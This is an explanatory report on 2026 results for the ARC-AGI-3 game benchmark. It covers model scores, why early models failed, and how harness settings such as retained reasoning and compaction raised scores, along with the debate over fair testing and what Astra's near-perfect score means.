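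| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness | Games | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | All frontier models at launch | below 1% | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.18% | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| By 30 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
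| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own | Public | OpenAI |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
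| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Probably Provider Adapter | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | Standard | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | ARC Prize |

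Most of the dates from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model but not the harness used. Faisal gives the autumn models' Standard scores, and Karten's *Continual Harness* (2026) gives the June figure. ARC Prize changed the Standard harness slightly around the time of the Opus 4.8 test by rewording its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

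Many other models still scored very low. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Why the early models failed

In the spring, ARC Prize studied 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, using a method described in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. It found three common errors.

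The most common failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture shown in the corner. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had identified a key that rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another key applying paint. It never combined the two actions, and it scored 0% on the game.

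Models also mistook the games for others in their training data. GPT-5.5 guessed that ls20, the symbol-matching game, was the brick-and-paddle game Breakout, and wasted actions on rules that did not apply. In other runs, models confused the games with Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban.

The third error was to win a level with a wrong theory of how the game worked. Opus played the first level of ka59 as if a click teleported its character, and the level was easy enough that it still won in 37 actions. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

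The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus settled early on a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then failed to act on it. In ar25, it noticed that movements were mirrored but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. (GPT-5.5 didn't reveal its reasoning in the normal tests, so this part of the study relies on separate runs in which ARC Prize prompted it to explain itself.)

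ARC Prize treated these as the models' errors, but the harness may have caused some of them. GPT-5.5 began each move without its earlier reasoning, which could explain why it kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. Opus's stubbornness is harder to explain this way.

### What a model loses between moves

When a harness calls a commercial model, it has to supply the history the model needs for its next move. A reasoning model first generates private reasoning about what the objects might be, which theory to test and what to do next, then gives a short visible answer containing the move. The official harness included the moves and brief visible notes in the next request but dropped the private reasoning.

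OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that in this setup, GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past actions but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move.

The model also lost the early part of the game because the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold only about 42 pictures. On a long level, the history no longer included the experiments that had shown what the controls did.

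OpenAI built its own version of the harness with two settings it already used in its products. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other used compaction, which summarizes old messages instead of deleting them. A summary loses most of the individual pictures, but it can preserve the rules and plans the model has worked out. It also frees up space, which helps because models perform slightly worse when their working memory is nearly full.

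With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text, mainly because it no longer had to reinterpret the game on every move. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model had passed the first. OpenAI did not publish a score for each setting alone, so their separate contributions are unknown. Using ARC Prize's records, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

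ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra in September showed the same effect on hidden games. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before answering:

| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
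| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort barely affected the score with the Provider Adapter but affected it greatly in the Standard harness. There, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. With reasoning switched off, the model may have done more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness kept.

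More thinking often lowered the cost of the whole test, presumably because a model that understands a game finishes it sooner. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. In games that Astra solved at the same effort in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also corrects a widespread comparison, which it had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

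Still, the headline understates the model's contribution. In OpenAI's July experiment, Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, even with retained reasoning and compaction. Astra's lowest score with the same two features was 96.7%, on the hidden games.

### Writing the rules as a program

Other developers had already reached nearly 100% on the public games by letting models run code and giving them a better memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes Schema, a harness in which the model decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter, then writes the rules of the game as a program. The program predicts the next picture from the current one and an action.

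Schema runs this program on the moves already made and compares its predictions with what happened. If they differ, the model revises the rules. Once they agree, the model plans its moves by searching inside the program, as The Duck can. Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows the advantage of writing an agent's rules as code instead of prose. An early agent kept its memory as prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106. Prose rules can't be executed, so the agent had no automatic way to find out that an earlier move contradicted one. Its successor wrote rules as scripts and ran them against the record of earlier moves.

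That successor used PRO-LONG, a Duke University harness that Fox, Wang and colleagues introduced in *PRO-LONG* (2026). Faisal doesn't name the paper that won Fox and co-authors the contest's paper track, but his description matches PRO-LONG. The work began before the launch. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a similar Duke harness from an early partnership, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent by the same four people, which scored 50.2% on the public games in March.

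PRO-LONG saves everything, whereas most memory systems have to choose what to save and can leave out a detail that matters 100 moves later. After each action, it adds the move, the resulting picture, the level, the score and a summary of the model's plan to a text file. The file can grow to more than 100,000 lines, too long to read on every turn, so the model searches it with text commands or Python. For instance, it might pull out only the moves that changed the score. In s5i5, Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed its recorded actions in its own simulation of the game, and it used the mismatches to correct a rule.

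Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with the same coding agents without the log. On the public games, the log added 18 points on average, and it helped most in games where the current picture doesn't show everything the player needs to know. In g50t, for example, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player has to remember that path and plan around it. Extra tools for writing notes added little. With Fable 5, PRO-LONG scored 97.4%, counting the better of two runs on each game.

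The plain coding agent was already strong without PRO-LONG's log. With the log, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2%. The log added 16 to 21 points in the models tested, so GPT-5.5 must have scored at least 20% without it. In the official harness, on the harder hidden games, it scored 0.43%. The difference in games can hardly explain that gap, so code tools and a longer memory must have helped a lot.

NVIDIA (2026) scored 100% across all 183 public levels in August with AVO, a coding agent it first used to speed up programs for graphics processors. AVO gives Claude Opus 5 a lasting memory, tools for running code, and a supervisor that watches the whole run and can step in when progress stalls. It used 12% fewer actions than VISTA, the image-based harness. NVIDIA compares its score with a "30% model baseline", but that figure matches Opus 5's score on the hidden games, while AVO's 100% is for the public levels,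 so the comparison probably overstates how much AVO added.

All these scores come from the public games, which are easier. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one. Developers can also watch their agents fail on the public games and adjust the harness. Schema also raised its score by rerunning any game on which its first model scored below 80, using another model or a higher effort setting, and keeping the better score. By August there was good evidence that existing models could learn these games with enough help. Astra's 99.9% in September was a stronger result because the games were hidden and the harness gave the model no code tools.

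The semi-private games could have leaked into training, but Astra's lower Standard score is some evidence against this. A model that had memorised the solutions probably wouldn't have lost 37 points when the harness dropped its reasoning.

### Which test is fair?

OpenAI argues that a benchmark should use the settings that customers use. It trains its models to think privately and to keep those thoughts in the conversation, so a harness that deletes them tests the model under unusual conditions.

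The foundation wanted a simple harness that was the same for every company. It argues that this makes models easier to compare and exposes their weaknesses, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. But an identical interface can still favour some models. A model that writes thorough visible notes loses less than one whose thinking is mostly hidden.

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he thinks it is fair to use general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score.

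The scores don't support the claim in The Decoder's headline, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the harder semi-private ones. If the two settings had also roughly tripled Sol's score on the semi-private games, Sol would have scored about 22% there.

The harness also changes which model ranks first. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% in the Standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, ahead of Fable 5.2's 97.7%, which probably also came from the adapter. The higher scores are more relevant to someone choosing a model for long tasks, since customers can use the same features.

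### How Astra played

GPT-6 Astra's notes looked more like algebra than prose. In the game s5i5, where the player extends and retracts coloured mechanisms, the model recorded their lengths, the screen position of each control and the order of the next few changes. In another game, wa30, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way the player was facing. ARC Prize had seen other models write such notes, but none so precise or compact.

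At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so Astra was being compared with the more successful testers. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even after learning to finish the games. It now thinks frontier models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

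ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict patrols. Another program checked its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

### What a perfect score means

ARC Prize called Astra's result a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do. It said the model had met the benchmark's challenge of working out how an unfamiliar world operates and achieving goals without instructions, but it did not claim that Astra was AGI. The games are small and deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same result), and each has a fixed goal, while real tasks are often unpredictable and have no clear end.

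According to Faisal, the foundation later linked the benchmark to the year's mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The foundation said these results draw on the same goal-finding, planning, memory and exploration as the games. Success in both areas doesn't establish that one set of abilities explains them, though the claim is plausible.

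Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, was also impressed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) said it was vindicating that the model builds symbolic world models, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. But he disputed the claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that Astra was AGI. Marcus said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and he expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

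The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or its successors.
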